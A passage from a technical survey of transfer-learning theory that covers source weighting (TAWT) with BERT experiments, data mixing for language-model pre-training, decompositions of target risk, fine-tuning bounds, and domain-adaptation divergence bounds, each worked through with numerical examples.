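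On the circle, the slope of a task's best-head risk is sin 2(θ − α). With weight 0.9 on the source at 0° and 0.1 on the source at 60°, the source-optimal angle is 2.9°. At that angle, the slope is 0.10 for the first source, −0.91 for the second and −0.81 for the target, and H is 1.71. This gives g = 0.05 for the first source and g = −0.43 for the second. The negative value means that more weight on the source at 60° would lower the target risk, as expected.

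(Chen and colleagues' formula for H holds the source heads fixed as the representation moves, although the heads would in fact adjust. Here this changes H from 1.71 to 1.85, which only shortens the step. In many dimensions it could change the direction as well.)

TAWT updates the weights by mirror descent. It multiplies each weight by exp(−η g_t), where η is the step size, and then rescales the weights to sum to 1. An ordinary gradient step could make a weight negative or change the sum. With η = 1, the weights on the circle go from 0.9 and 0.1 to 0.85 and 0.15, and the distance falls from 0.21 to 0.18.

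In practice TAWT alternates between a few training steps on the weighted sources, a few steps on the target head and one update of the source weights, without ever solving the inner problem completely.

### Shortcuts in the gradient

H is far too large to compute and invert for BERT, which has over 100 million parameters. Chen and colleagues therefore replace g_t with −c times the cosine similarity between the target's gradient and the source's gradient, each estimated from 64 examples. A source gains weight if a step that lowers its loss would also lower the target's loss.

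This keeps the direction of the gradients but discards their size. On the circle, where the representation has a single parameter, the cosine similarity is always 1 or −1. With c = 1 and η = 1, the first update takes the weight at 0° from 0.9 to 0.55, which is nearly ideal. The next takes it to 0.14, and after that it alternates between 0.55 and 0.14. With millions of parameters, the similarities vary more smoothly, and for pre-training they tend to be so small that Chen and colleagues tried values of c up to 100.

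Updating the weights after only a few training steps creates a different problem. Das and colleagues give an example with one parameter θ and two training domains, whose losses are θ²/2 and (θ − 1)²/2. The target loss is also θ²/2, so all the weight belongs on the first domain. But if θ starts far to the left, the second domain pulls it to the right slightly harder, and for the moment this lowers the target loss faster. When the learner looks one step ahead, the weight on the first domain goes to 0, exactly the wrong answer. When it looks far enough ahead, the weight can come as close to 1 as desired. (The cosine shortcut happens to avoid this trap. Far to the left, both domains have similarity 1 with the target, so the weights stay equal until θ passes 0, and after that they move the right way.)

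Das and colleagues also find that, for a fixed budget of N training steps, the number of steps between weight updates should grow like log N with exact gradients and like √(N log N) with noisy ones. The proof assumes that each domain's loss is strongly convex, which a neural network's loss is not.

### The BERT experiments

In 2021, Chen and colleagues tested TAWT on four tasks that label the words of a sentence: part-of-speech tagging, chunking (dividing a sentence into phrases), predicate detection and named entity recognition. Each task in turn was the target, with 100 to 500 labelled sentences, and the other three were sources with about 9,000 sentences each. The pre-training setup trained the model on the sources, then fine-tuned the whole model on the target. The joint training setup used all four tasks at once, with a weight for the target as well as the sources. The scores are averaged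 over the four targets, using accuracy for part-of-speech tagging and F1 (which combines precision and recall) for the others.

| Training method | Fixed default weights | Weights learned by TAWT |
|---|---|---|
| Target-only learning | 44.2 | – |
| Pre-training | 59.5 | 61.6 |
| Joint training | 62.1 | 66.1 |
| Normalised joint training | 77.8 | 79.2 |

Learned weights raised the average every time, but a much simpler change, correcting for sample size, helped more. Ordinary joint training weights each task by its number of sentences, so a target with 100 sentences gets about 0.4% of the weight. Normalised joint training starts each task at 25%. This correction alone raised the average by 15.7 points, compared with 4.1 for learned weights alone. Adding learned weights to the correction gained only another 1.4 points.

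The final weights suggest that TAWT was largely making the same correction. It gave the target 87–89% of the weight in joint training and 99% or more in the normalised version. The three sources shared the rest almost equally. The target is at distance 0 from itself, so the objective favours weight on the target whatever the sources are like. These gains are therefore only weak evidence that TAWT can distinguish a close source from a distant one.

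The gap to target-only learning may not be entirely due to the sources either. In one run, the target task, part-of-speech tagging, had 99.86% of the weight throughout, yet accuracy was 86.9%, against 34.4% for target-only learning. Many representations fit 100 sentences equally well, and even sources with very little weight might determine which one is learned. But the baseline could also have been undertrained, since four passes over 100 sentences in batches of 32, the listed settings, give only 16 updates.

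Pre-training is a cleaner test because the target has no weight. For named entity recognition, TAWT put 92% of the weight on part-of-speech tagging, and the score rose from 41.2 to 46.2. Named entity recognition alone accounts for more than half of the average gain. For chunking and predicate detection, the learned weights stayed close to equal.

If these gains came from finding weights with a small task distance, training with the final weights from the beginning should work at least as well. But with the final weights fixed throughout, pre-training averaged 59.1, slightly below the 59.5 for default weights, and named entity recognition fell to 39.8. Chen and colleagues suggest that the importance of a source may change during training. That is plausible, but the task distance is defined for one fixed set of weights, so it doesn't describe weights that change over time.

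Fine-tuning weakens the link to the theory further, because it can remove the risk that the task distance measures. With enough target labels, the source weights may hardly matter, and the experiments partly support this. With 500 to 1,000 target sentences, and without chunking, weighted pre-training gained 1.1 points on average. In normalised joint training for named entity recognition, with 8,000 target sentences and ten times as much source data, learned weights scored slightly lower than default weights (79.9 against 80.3).

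The experiments are decent evidence that gradient agreement is a useful guide when target labels are scarce, but weak evidence for the bound, because nobody measured the task distance in any of these runs. Chen and colleagues say they know of no efficient way to estimate it without training the model. In a simulation, they made source tasks less like the target by randomising a growing share of the labels used to construct them. The source data helped more when that share was small, as the theory predicts, but the share is only a stand-in for the distance.

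### Weighting data for language models

The same nested problem now arises in choosing training data for language models. A pre-training corpus consists of domains such as web pages, code and mathematics, and data mixing sets their proportions. In *Data Mixing for Large Language Models Pretraining*, Chen, Miao and colleagues (2026) state it as an inner problem of training the model on a weighted mixture and an outer problem of choosing the weights that give the lowest validation loss. Unlike in TAWT, every domain has the same task, predicting text, so there are no separate source heads.

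*Dynamic Gradient Alignment for Online Data Mixing* (2024) also uses the gradient shortcut, adjusting domain weights during pre-training by comparing each domain's gradient with that of a small target set. According to *R&B* (2025), each round takes one batch from every domain and one from the target set, and computes the inner products of their gradients. Updating the weights only occasionally limits the extra computation.

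More recently, Driss, Frick and colleagues (2026), in *High-Value Training Data from Noisy, Diverse Sources*, differentiated the target loss through long stretches of training to learn a separate weight for every example. They trained reward models, which score a chatbot's answers by how much people would prefer them, on about 155,000 comparisons by users of the chatbot-rating site Arena. The target was a set of 6,796 comparisons in science, mathematics and coding. Without learned weights, the loss on held-out target comparisons was 0.663, only slightly better than the 0.693 a model would get by treating every comparison as a toss-up. Learned weights reduced it to 0.557. Differentiating through only a few training steps at a time worked significantly worse, in line with Das and colleagues' example.

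Driss and colleagues also found that using 250 target comparisons to set the weights and training on the rest gave a lower held-out loss than training on all of them, for every total number of comparisons they tried.

They support this with a theorem on linear regression that compares fine-tuning with selecting source data. Source labels agree with the target's on half of the input space and are off by a small amount δ on the other half, and there are fewer target examples than input dimensions. One learner trains on the source data and then fine-tunes until it fits the target examples exactly. The other uses the target examples only to select a subset of the source data. As the amount of source data grows, the selecting learner's risk goes to 0, while the fine-tuned learner's stays above a constant times δ². There are too few target examples to correct every feature that the bad labels distorted,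 but enough for a learner to identify good source data. The theorem proves that weighting can beat fine-tuning, but it doesn't show that this usually happens, because it covers specially constructed input distributions and assumes that the learner can find the best subset.

For large models, repeated training runs at full size are too expensive, so practitioners usually learn the weights on small ones. The theory does not justify this in general, because the task distance depends on the representation class. In the circle example, the weights matter a great deal when the representation is a one-number projection, but hardly matter when it can keep two numbers. The evidence is nevertheless encouraging. Driss and colleagues learned weights with a 0.5-billion-parameter model and found that the same weights also improved models with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters. *Olmix* (Chen, Murray and colleagues,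 2026), which presents the mixing framework behind the open language model Olmo 3, compares rankings of mixtures from small models with those from a 1-billion-parameter model. The rank correlation was above 0.89 for small models with at least 15 million parameters, but 0.73 for those with 1 million.

How strictly to select data seems to depend on the size of the training run. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) ranks web documents by their similarity to benchmark questions and trains only on the top-ranked ones. Across more than 500 models, this matched the results of a strong existing filter with about half the computation. The best cut-off was the top 3% of the data for small training runs and the top 30% for runs with a thousand times the computation. Perhaps larger models, like the two-number representation on the circle, can represent what many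 sources have in common without compromising between them. The study does not test this explanation.

Chen, Miao and colleagues report that uniform weights and weights proportional to domain size are still strong baselines. In *Olmix*, learned mixtures beat proportional weights by about 12% on downstream tasks and reached the same performance in a third of the training steps. But Baniecki, Biecek and Pawelczyk (2026), in *LinMix*, show that a learned mixture can also do worse than proportional weights. They trained models with 4 billion parameters on mixtures aimed at GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The model trained with proportional weights solved 21.4% of the problems, compared with 33.7% for their own method and 13.5% for an earlier method, RegMix. RegMix had chosen similar mixtures for commonsense reasoning, coding and mathematics, so its weights hardly reflected the target.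 Each GSM8K score comes from a single training run.

Even well-chosen weights are good only for the specified target. In the study of benchmark-matched documents, models trained towards the standard benchmarks did best on those benchmarks but lost some of their broader abilities. Models trained towards 39 other benchmarks remained competitive on the standard ones.

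## How the target's excess risk splits into learning terms and a distance term

Suppose stage one learns a representation φ̂ from finitely many source examples, and stage two fits a head f̂ on top of it using finitely many target labels. The pair can have excess risk on the target because f̂ is not the best head for φ̂, because φ̂ is not the representation that unlimited source data would produce, or because even that representation does not suit the target. Chen and colleagues bound each of these contributions separately and add the bounds.

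### The derivation

Let φ*_0 be the best representation for the target and φ̄ a source-optimal one. The excess target risk is L_0(φ̂, f̂) − L*_0(φ*_0). Subtracting L*_0(φ̂) and adding it back changes nothing, and neither does doing the same with L*_0(φ̄). Regrouping gives

excess target risk = [L_0(φ̂, f̂) − L*_0(φ̂)] + [L*_0(φ̂) − L*_0(φ̄)] + [L*_0(φ̄) − L*_0(φ*_0)].

The brackets are, in order, the head error, the representation error and the task distance. (If several source-optimal representations tie, the task distance is the largest value that the last bracket can take.)

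On the circle, put the source at 0° and the target at 30°. Suppose stage one learns a representation that is 5.7° off the source, on the side away from the target, and stage two returns a head of 0.91 when the best head is 0.81. The head error is (0.91 − 0.81)² = 0.01, the representation error is 0.09 and the task distance is 0.25. Their sum, 0.35, is exactly the risk of the learned representation and head on the target.

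So far this is only bookkeeping. To get a guarantee, Chen and colleagues replace each bracket with an upper limit.

Stage one does not use the target labels, so φ̂ can be treated as a fixed function in stage two, and the usual argument about empirical risk applies to the heads alone. The head error is therefore of order √(ν_F/n_0), where ν_F measures the complexity of the heads and n_0 is the number of target labels.

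To bound the representation error, we first apply the same argument to the source data, which bounds the excess source risk e(φ̂). Transferability then implies that the representation error adds at most C · e(φ̂)^(1/ρ) to the target risk. The last bracket becomes the task distance.

These replacements can make the bound much looser. If stage one had missed by 5.7° towards the target, the representation error would have been −0.08, but the bound would still have added a positive amount for it.

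The argument also assumes that training finds the exact minimum of the empirical risk. If stage one stops 0.01 above the minimum, the excess source risk can be 0.01 higher, and with ρ = 2 and C = 1 this alone can add 0.1 to the target risk. *Error Analysis of Deep Learning* (2026) therefore keeps a separate term for a head that training has not fully optimised. *Joint Contrastive-Adversarial Representation Learning for Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (2026) uses a similar split, with a term for how well a neural network can approximate the ideal head. Chen and colleagues don't need this approximation term because they compare only with allowed heads.

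### Fixed source weights

When somebody fixes the source weights in advance, the amount of source data enters the bound through an effective sample size,

N(ω) = 1 / (ω_1²/n_1 + … + ω_T²/n_T),

where n_t is the number of examples from source t. The reason is that replacing one example from source t changes the weighted empirical risk by at most ω_t/n_t. A source with a large weight and few examples therefore makes the average unstable. The excess source risk is of order

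√( (ν_Φ + T·ν_F) / N(ω) ),

where ν_Φ measures the complexity of the representations. The heads count T times because every source needs its own.

With n examples from each of T sources, the effective sample size N is nT under equal weights and n when one source gets all the weight. Concentrating the weight on fewer sources therefore raises the limit on excess source risk, an effect that the task distance does not include. In the BERT experiments, the learned pre-training weights for named entity recognition were 0.92, 0.05 and 0.04. These weights give an effective sample size of about 1.2n, compared with 3n for equal weights, so the limit is 1.6 times as high.

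### The theorem for learned weights

Chen and colleagues' main theorem covers weights that the algorithm learns from target data. Write n for the number of examples per source and κ for the largest allowed ratio between two weights. Leaving out the terms for the confidence level, the theorem guarantees with high probability that the excess target risk is at most

C′ · [ √(ν_F/n_0) + κ^(1/ρ) · ( ν_Φ/(nT) + (ν_F + ln T)/n )^(1/(2ρ)) ] + dist(ω̂),

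where ω̂ are the learned weights. The constant C′ does not depend on the sample sizes, but it does depend on the transferability constants C and ρ. Besides transferability near the source optimum, the theorem has several assumptions.

The loss must lie between 0 and 1, so that no single example can change an average by much. The loss and the heads must also be Lipschitz, meaning their outputs change at most in proportion to the change in their inputs. Two representations that give nearly the same features therefore have nearly the same risk.

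The complexity assumption is that roughly (1/ε)^ν_Φ representations are enough to approximate every member of Φ to within ε, and similarly for the heads, with exponent ν_F. The proof can then treat an infinite class almost like a finite one, with ν_Φ and ν_F replacing the logarithm of the number of candidates.

The sources must have roughly equal numbers of examples, and every weight must be nonzero and at most κ times any other. The proof has to control the source error for all allowed weights at once, and these limits stop any one source from dominating. Covering all the weights adds only the ln T, which is 2.3 for ten sources, but the factor κ increases the bound more. The weights for named entity recognition need κ = 23, which multiplies the representation term by 23 when ρ = 1, compared with the factor of 1.6 estimated from the effective sample size.

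Finally, the algorithm must split the target labels, using half to learn the weights and half to fit the head. Otherwise, φ̂ would depend on the labels that stage two uses and would no longer count as a fixed function. Chen and colleagues split the labels only in the theory. In their experiments, they use all the labels for both purposes.

The last term in the theorem's bound is the task distance at the weights the algorithm learns, which may be larger than the smallest distance any weighting could achieve. The proof does not rely on TAWT choosing weights for low target loss, so the same guarantee would hold for weights drawn at random from the allowed range. The theorem therefore does not show that the learned weights are good, and any case for TAWT over fixed weights has to come from the experiments.

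### An illustration with numbers

Setting the constants C′ and κ to 1 shows how the terms compare, although the theorem does not give their numerical values. In this example, the heads have complexity 10 and the representations have complexity 10,000. There are ten sources with 100,000 examples each, 1,000 target labels and a task distance of 0.05.

The head term is √(10/1,000) = 0.1. The quantity in the round brackets is about 0.01, and nearly all of it comes from the representation. The representation term is therefore 0.1 for ρ = 1 and 0.32 for ρ = 2. The table also shows the effect of a hundredfold increase in source data.

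| | 100,000 examples per source | 10 million examples per source |
|---|---|---|
| Head term | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Representation term, ρ = 1 | 0.10 | 0.01 |
| Representation term, ρ = 2 | 0.32 | 0.10 |
| Task distance | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Total, ρ = 1 | 0.25 | 0.16 |
| Total, ρ = 2 | 0.47 | 0.25 |

Target-only learning has to learn the representation from the 1,000 target labels too. Its bound is √(10,010/1,000), or about 3.2, which is vacuous. With transfer, the million source examples pay for the representation instead. (This compares two upper bounds. A bound of 3.2 does not prove that target-only learning would do badly.)

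More source data reduces only the representation term. The size of the reduction depends on how the data are divided among the sources, because the part of the term that comes from the source heads depends on the number of examples per source. With 100 examples per source, the representation term is at least √(10/100) ≈ 0.32 however many sources there are, even for ρ = 1.

Chen and colleagues' experiments show a plateau like the one in the illustration. They used 500 labelled target sentences for named entity recognition and increased the source data from 1 to 128 times that amount. With normalised joint training, F1 rose from 38.6 to 63.6 at 32 times, then fell slightly to 62.3 at 128 times. Training only on target sentences, as many as the source and target sentences combined at 32 times, gave 83.2. The task distance could explain the plateau, but so could the head term, since the number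 of target labels stayed at 500. The theorem also doesn't strictly cover these runs, because Chen and colleagues trained the representation on target data as well.

With enough target labels, learning from the target alone has a better guarantee than transfer. This happens by about four million labels at the latest, because the target-only bound reaches 0.05 there and the transfer bound never falls below the distance of 0.05. With 100,000 examples per source, it happens much earlier, at about 410,000 target labels for ρ = 1 and 70,000 for ρ = 2, where transfer is slower.

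The BERT experiments are consistent with this. When there was eight times as much source data as target data, joint training beat target-only learning by 24 points with 500 target sentences, but by only 1 point with 8,000.

### A split for pre-training with a different loss

Deng and colleagues derive a similar bound for pre-training that precedes a classification task with its own loss. Let B be the largest possible value of the classification loss and G the fastest rate at which it can change with the prediction. With probability at least 1 − δ, the excess target risk is at most the sum of

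- C · (excess pre-training risk)^β, the representation term, where β corresponds to 1/ρ;
- 4G · R + 4B√(ln(1/δ)/n), the head term, where n is the number of target labels;
- 4B · TV, a term for the difference between pre-training inputs and target inputs;
- the excess target risk of the best pre-training representation under its best head, which is the task distance for that representation.

R is the Rademacher complexity of the heads on the learned features. It measures how closely the best head can match random signs assigned to the target examples. Heads that can match random signs can also overfit the real labels.

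TV is the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that the two input distributions assign to the same event. It is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that never produce the same input.

The input term is necessary because Deng and colleagues' transferability condition concerns risk on the pre-training inputs. They start from the target inputs, switch to the pre-training inputs to apply the condition, and then switch back. Each switch adds 2B · TV to the bound, which gives the factor of 4. Chen and colleagues have no such term because they define transferability and distance directly by risk on the target. A change of inputs affects their bound through ρ, C and the distance instead.

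With a factor of 4, this term alone exceeds B once TV passes 1/4, and the bound is then vacuous however much data there is. The factor can be reduced. The proof adds up the absolute differences between the two distributions, but where the target distribution gives an input less probability, the difference is negative and can be dropped. For a loss between 0 and B, each move between the distributions then adds at most B · TV, and the term does not exceed B until TV passes 1/2.

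This does not help with the masked autoencoder, which is pre-trained on images with missing patches. If the patches are visibly blank, almost every pre-training image has them and almost no target image does, so TV is close to 1. Deng and colleagues note that masking may increase this term, but with visibly blank patches the term is large enough to make the guarantee vacuous.

Total variation also counts differences between inputs whether or not they matter for the task. If the circle of source inputs had a radius of 1.5 instead of √2, no input could come from both tasks and TV would be 1, but the best projection for every task would stay the same.

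The complexity R is more useful in practice because, for two-class problems, its upper bound does not depend on the true labels. Deng and colleagues estimate it from unlabelled target inputs and penalise it during pre-training. They pre-trained a masked autoencoder on 50,000 images from CIFAR-10 and used 4,096 labelled images from another collection, STL-10, as the target. The penalty raised test accuracy from 55.3% to 56.8% with a frozen encoder, and from 70.8% to 71.5% with the whole network fine-tuned. These gains are small, and they support penalising complexity more than they support the bound as a whole.

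### Does a non-zero distance make fine-tuning necessary?

Chen and colleagues write that fine-tuning is necessary whenever the task distance is not zero, because the representation learned from the sources does not converge to the best one for the target. This is right with unlimited data, as long as the source weights and the model stay the same.

In *A Theoretical Analysis of Fine-tuning with Linear Teachers*, Shachaf, Brutzkus and Globerson (2021) study deep linear networks, which multiply the input by several matrices in a row. They prove that if such a network is trained on one source task from weights near zero and its first layer is then frozen, it can output only multiples of the source function, no matter how much target data is available.

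Their result also shows that the worst case in the definition of task distance can be realistic. In the example where a representation on the circle could keep two numbers, the worst source-optimal matrix kept the source's direction and discarded the other. Gradient descent from small initial weights finds that kind of solution, even though the layers have room for both directions. Shachaf and colleagues suggest using larger initial weights or several source tasks to avoid this.

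A non-zero distance is a weaker reason to fine-tune the representation when data is limited. In the numerical example, the distance contributes 0.05 to a bound of 0.25. Removing it would lower the bound to 0.20, but fine-tuning would require estimating a representation of complexity 10,000 from 1,000 labels. More target labels for the head or more source data would each offer a larger reduction. The distance becomes the main obstacle only when it exceeds the learning terms, as it would in this example if it were 0.5.

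The generic bound of 3.2 overstates the cost of fine-tuning, however, because it ignores the fact that training starts from a good representation. *How Fine-Tuning Allows for Effective Meta-Learning* (2021) gives a better estimate for tasks whose best representations differ only slightly. If fine-tuning may change the representation by at most δ_0, measured by a matrix norm, the target risk is of order

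k/n_0 + δ_0 · √(tr Σ / n_0) + (source error),

where k is the number of features and tr Σ is the total variance of the inputs. A term that shrinks with more target labels has replaced the constant distance.

We can use this to estimate when fine-tuning has a better guarantee than freezing the representation. For uncorrelated inputs with variance 1 and head weights of length 1, freezing a representation that is off by δ_0 increases the squared error by at most δ_0². A distance of 0.05 therefore corresponds to δ_0 ≈ 0.22. With 1,000 input dimensions and constants of 1, the fine-tuning term falls below 0.05 only after about 20,000 target labels. With fewer labels, the frozen representation has the better guarantee.

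Fine-tuning can do better in practice than this suggests. In Deng and colleagues' experiment, fine-tuning the whole network beat the frozen encoder by 15.5 points with only 4,096 labels, even though the network fitted its training set perfectly. The frozen encoder reached only 65.7% accuracy even on the training images, so no linear head on it was likely to do much better on new ones. More labels therefore probably would not have raised the frozen encoder's test accuracy to the fine-tuned network's 70.8%.

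Fine-tuning is also not the only way to remove the distance. Better source weights can sometimes do it, and so can extra features. Jiao, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Deep Transfer Learning*, keep the source representation frozen and add a second function of the input, which a penalty keeps statistically independent of the source features. How fast the error falls depends on how much this second function has to learn. If the source features are sufficient, halving the error that comes from limited target data takes 4 times as many labels. If the missing part depends on 2 directions of the input, the guaranteed rate implies 1,024 times as many, and if the source features are useless and the input has 10 dimensions, 67 million times as many. (These figures assume that the missing function is Lipschitz but otherwise arbitrary.)

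Jiao and colleagues tested the method on Office-Home, a set of pictures of everyday objects in four styles, using three styles as sources and the fourth as the target. Average accuracy was 79.1% with the source features alone and 84.0% with the extra features. With the extra features but no independence penalty, it was 79.2%, so the extra features were not enough by themselves. The second network was pretrained on ImageNet, a large image collection, so it did not have to learn from scratch on the target labels. On TerraIncognita, another image collection, the full method reached 84.2%, compared with 87.1% for ordinary training.

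The reverse claim, that a zero distance makes fine-tuning unnecessary, also holds only with unlimited source data. If source and target are both at 0° on the circle and source training misses by 5.7°, a risk of 0.01 remains, which fine-tuning can remove. *LLM-Inspired Pretrain-Then-Finetune for Small-Data, Large-Scale Optimization* (2026) instead describes an ideal case in which the pre-training and target distributions coincide and the pre-trained model is already optimal.

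### What bounds for fine-tuned models use instead

When fine-tuning can change the representation, the final risk can fall below the best-head risk after stage one. Bounds for fine-tuned models often use the distance between the weights before and after fine-tuning, or between the ideal weights for each task.

Linear regression shows why. The predictor on the circle is a vector w with output w·x, fine-tuned by gradient descent from the source solution. Each target example corrects w only along the direction of its input. For tasks at 0° and 30°, the squared distance between the ideal weights is 0.27. One target label removes half of this on average, leaving a risk of 0.13, whereas starting from w = 0 would leave 0.5. A second label, for an input in a different direction, reduces the risk to 0 in both cases.

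A source can be ideal for a frozen representation but harmful as a starting point for fine-tuning, because the task distance can be zero even when the weight distance is large. For a target at 180°, the task distance is 0, and with a frozen projection a single label is enough to find the right head, a = −1. But the squared weight distance is 4, the largest possible value for these tasks. After one label, fine-tuning from the source weights has an average risk of 2, which is worse than starting from zero or always predicting zero.

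Shachaf and colleagues extend the weight-distance bound to very wide two-layer networks with linear source and target tasks. For n target labels, the risk is at most

6 · ‖θ_T − θ_S‖ / √n

plus a term of order √(ln n / n), where θ_S and θ_T are the ideal source and target weights. With 1,000 labels and weights of length 1, the first term is 0.10 for tasks 30° apart and 0.38 for tasks 180° apart.

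They also show that plain weight distance misses important factors. Differences along directions where the target inputs vary strongly are easier to correct because they show up sooner in the data. Depth also matters. If the target weights are a positive multiple of the source weights, an infinitely deep linear network needs only one target example to reach zero risk, while a one-layer network still has to correct the scale.

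To test this, Shachaf and colleagues trained linear models to tell two handwritten digits apart, then fine-tuned them on another pair of digits. With 15 target examples, squared weight distance explained 68% of the variation in accuracy across pairs of tasks, and their bound, which includes the variance of the inputs, explained 89%. They tested only how well the bound tracked the results, because they did not expect it to be numerically accurate.

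Other bounds depend on how far the weights may move. *Specific Algorithmic Interpretability of Neural Networks* (2026) bounds the gap between training and test loss by a term proportional to R/√M, where R is the largest allowed distance from a predefined network and M is the number of training examples. Halving R gives the same guarantee with a quarter of the examples, but this reduction only helps if a good predictor lies within the smaller distance.

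One way to keep the movement small is to penalise it. *Linearization Explains Fine-Tuning in Large Language Models* (2026) derives an upper bound on the movement that grows with training time t like (1 − e^(−λt))/λ, where λ is the strength of the penalty. This factor never exceeds 100 when λ = 0.01, but without a penalty it equals t and so grows indefinitely.

*Beyond LoRA* (2026) uses a layer-by-layer analysis to bound the fine-tuned network's generalisation gap by the pre-trained network's gap plus a term that depends on the norms of the pre-trained weights and of their updates. But training and test loss can both be high even when the gap between them is small, and a network whose weights barely change may fit the target badly.

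Deng and colleagues object that bounds based on weight distance or the curvature of the loss do not explicitly include the similarity of the two tasks or the amount of data in each stage. These bounds are also hard to use for choosing a source, because how far the weights will move is usually unknown until after fine-tuning.

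## Bounds built on distances between data distributions

Computing the task distance requires labels from both tasks. An older approach compares the tasks' data distributions instead, and several of its measures need only unlabelled inputs. It comes from research on domain adaptation, where the learner has labelled source examples but, in the standard setting, no target labels. For instance, a spam filter trained on one person's email may have to work for a new user who has not yet marked anything as spam. Without target labels, the learner cannot fit a new head, so these bounds concern a whole predictor applied to the target unchanged.

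### Source risk, divergence and joint error

*Analysis of Representations for Domain Adaptation* (Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues, 2006) starts from the intuition that adaptation depends on a good feature representation. *A theory of learning from different domains* (Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues, 2010) gives the standard form of their bound, which covers two-class problems, where risk is the error rate.

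Call the source P and the target Q, and write R_P(h) and R_Q(h) for the risks of a classifier h. Any two classifiers h and h′ disagree on some region of the inputs. A source input falls in that region with probability P(h ≠ h′), and a target input with probability Q(h ≠ h′). The H-delta-H divergence, written d, is twice the largest difference between these two probabilities over all pairs of classifiers in the allowed class H. The joint error λ is the lowest sum of source and target risk that any single classifier in H achieves. For every h in H,

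R_Q(h) ≤ R_P(h) + ½d + λ.

The proof uses the triangle inequality. Let h* be the classifier that achieves λ. Then

R_Q(h) ≤ R_Q(h*) + Q(h ≠ h*)

≤ R_Q(h*) + P(h ≠ h*) + ½d

≤ R_Q(h*) + R_P(h*) + R_P(h) + ½d.

The first line holds because wherever h is wrong on the target, either h* is wrong too or the two disagree. The second replaces target inputs with source inputs, which changes the probability of disagreement by at most ½d. The third holds because wherever h and h* disagree on the source, at least one of them is wrong. The first two terms of the last line add up to λ.

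Label noise enters the bound three times, once through the source risk and twice through λ. Suppose that source and target are the same distribution and that noise flips 10% of the labels. The best classifier then has a risk of 0.1 on both, so λ is 0.2 and the bound is 0.3. With 17% noise, the bound exceeds 0.5, the risk of random guessing, and is vacuous even though source and target are identical.

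Mansour, Mohri and Rostamizadeh (2009), in *Domain Adaptation*, avoid this by comparing h with the best source classifier rather than with the noisy labels. When one classifier is best for both tasks, their bound is the sum of that classifier's target risk, the probability that h disagrees with it on source inputs, and a divergence. In the example with 10% noise, the bound for the best classifier is 0.1, exactly its target risk. The divergence, called the discrepancy distance, is the largest difference, over all pairs h and h′, between their average loss against each other on source inputs and on target inputs. It equals ½d for error rates and also works for other losses. The bound requires a loss that satisfies the triangle inequality, which squared error does not, because the squared error between 0 and 2 is 4, while the squared errors from 0 to 1 and from 1 to 2 add up to only 2.

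### Estimating the divergence

The divergence involves no labels, and for a class of limited complexity, a finite sample of inputs is enough to estimate it. Total variation, which considers every possible region, generally can't be estimated from a finite sample. Ben-David and colleagues turn the estimation into a classification problem. They take equal numbers of source and target inputs, mark the source inputs 0 and the target inputs 1, and look for the classifier that best tells them apart. If its error rate is e, the divergence between the two samples is 2(1 − 2e).

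The classifier must come from the class of disagreement regions, which is richer than H. If it does no better than chance, the estimate is 0. If it is wrong a quarter of the time, the estimate is 0.5, and the bound is vacuous for balanced classes. The bound can therefore be useful only when source and target inputs are hard to tell apart. Photographs and drawings of the same objects, for example, are probably easy to tell apart.

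The theorem also adds an allowance for sampling error. For a class of VC dimension 10, at 95% confidence, the allowance is 0.57 with 10,000 inputs from each distribution and 0.07 with a million. Finding the best classifier is computationally intractable for most reasonable classes, so Ben-David and colleagues train an approximate one. If it separates the inputs less well than the best classifier would, it underestimates the divergence, and the computed number may no longer be an upper bound.

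The choice of H also matters, because enlarging the class can only lower λ and can only raise the divergence. Zhao, Tachet des Combes and colleagues (2019), in *On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation*, note that a class containing only the two constant classifiers makes the divergence 0 for any pair of distributions, while a class containing every classifier turns it into total variation. With only the constant classifiers and balanced labels, λ is 1, because each classifier is wrong half the time on each task.

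### Other measures and what they require

Hanneke and Kpotufe (2024), in *Help Me Help You*, derive bounds on excess target risk from several other measures. The simplest is the Y-discrepancy, the largest difference between the source risk and the target risk of any one predictor in the class. Excess target risk is at most

excess source risk + Y-discrepancy + (lowest source risk − lowest target risk).

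This bound holds for essentially any loss and makes no assumption about how the source and target labels are related, because it measures risk on the actual labels. However, computing it requires target labels.

The Y-discrepancy can also be much too large, because it is determined by the worst predictor in the class. In the regression problem on the circle, with heads limited to |a| ≤ 1, tasks 30° apart have a Y-discrepancy of 1.04. This makes the bound vacuous, although the best source predictor has a target risk of only 0.27. One predictor that produces this value points at 105° and has a source risk of 2.5, so no sensible training run would return it. A localised version considers only predictors whose excess source risk is below a chosen limit, and compares excess risks. With a limit of 0.01, the bound on target risk falls to 0.38, which is exactly the highest target risk among these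 predictors.

Another measure, the Wasserstein distance, is the smallest average distance that probability has to move to turn the source inputs into the target inputs. The bound for squared error has three conditions: the average label for a given input is the same in both tasks and is itself a function in the class; every predictor stays between −M and M; and no predictor changes faster than L times the change in its input. Excess target risk is then at most

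excess source risk + 8ML · (Wasserstein distance).

The factor 8ML limits how fast the squared difference between a predictor and the best one can change. The difference changes at a rate of at most 2L and never exceeds 2M, so squaring it multiplies the rate by at most 4M.

Density ratios give a different kind of bound. Suppose that the tasks share the same label probabilities for every input, an assumption called covariate shift, and that the density of target inputs is nowhere more than C times that of source inputs. If some predictor in the class is also optimal at every single input, then

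excess target risk ≤ C · (excess source risk).

This bound multiplies the source risk by the distance instead of adding the distance to it, so the guarantee keeps improving as source data accumulate. It is a special case of the transfer exponent, with an exponent of 1. But C is infinite if the target can produce inputs that the source never does.

For linear regression, the covariance matrices of the inputs can replace the densities. If the best source predictor is also best on the target, C is the largest ratio, over all directions, of the mean squared target input to the mean squared source input.

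These measures can give completely different results. Suppose the source inputs lie on the usual circle of radius √2, the target inputs lie on a circle of radius 1.6, and the labels follow the same rule. No input occurs in both, so the density ratio is infinite. The inputs have to move by only 0.19, but the Wasserstein bound adds 2.4 to the source risk, which is more than the target risk of always predicting zero, 1.28. The covariance ratio is 1.28 in every direction, which matches the change in risk exactly, because every linear predictor's target risk is 1.28 times its source risk.

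### The joint error cannot be measured without target labels

A two-class version of the circle shows how much the bound depends on λ. The label is the sign of u(α)·x, and the classifiers are straight lines through the centre. Two classifiers whose directions differ by θ disagree on a fraction θ/180° of the inputs.

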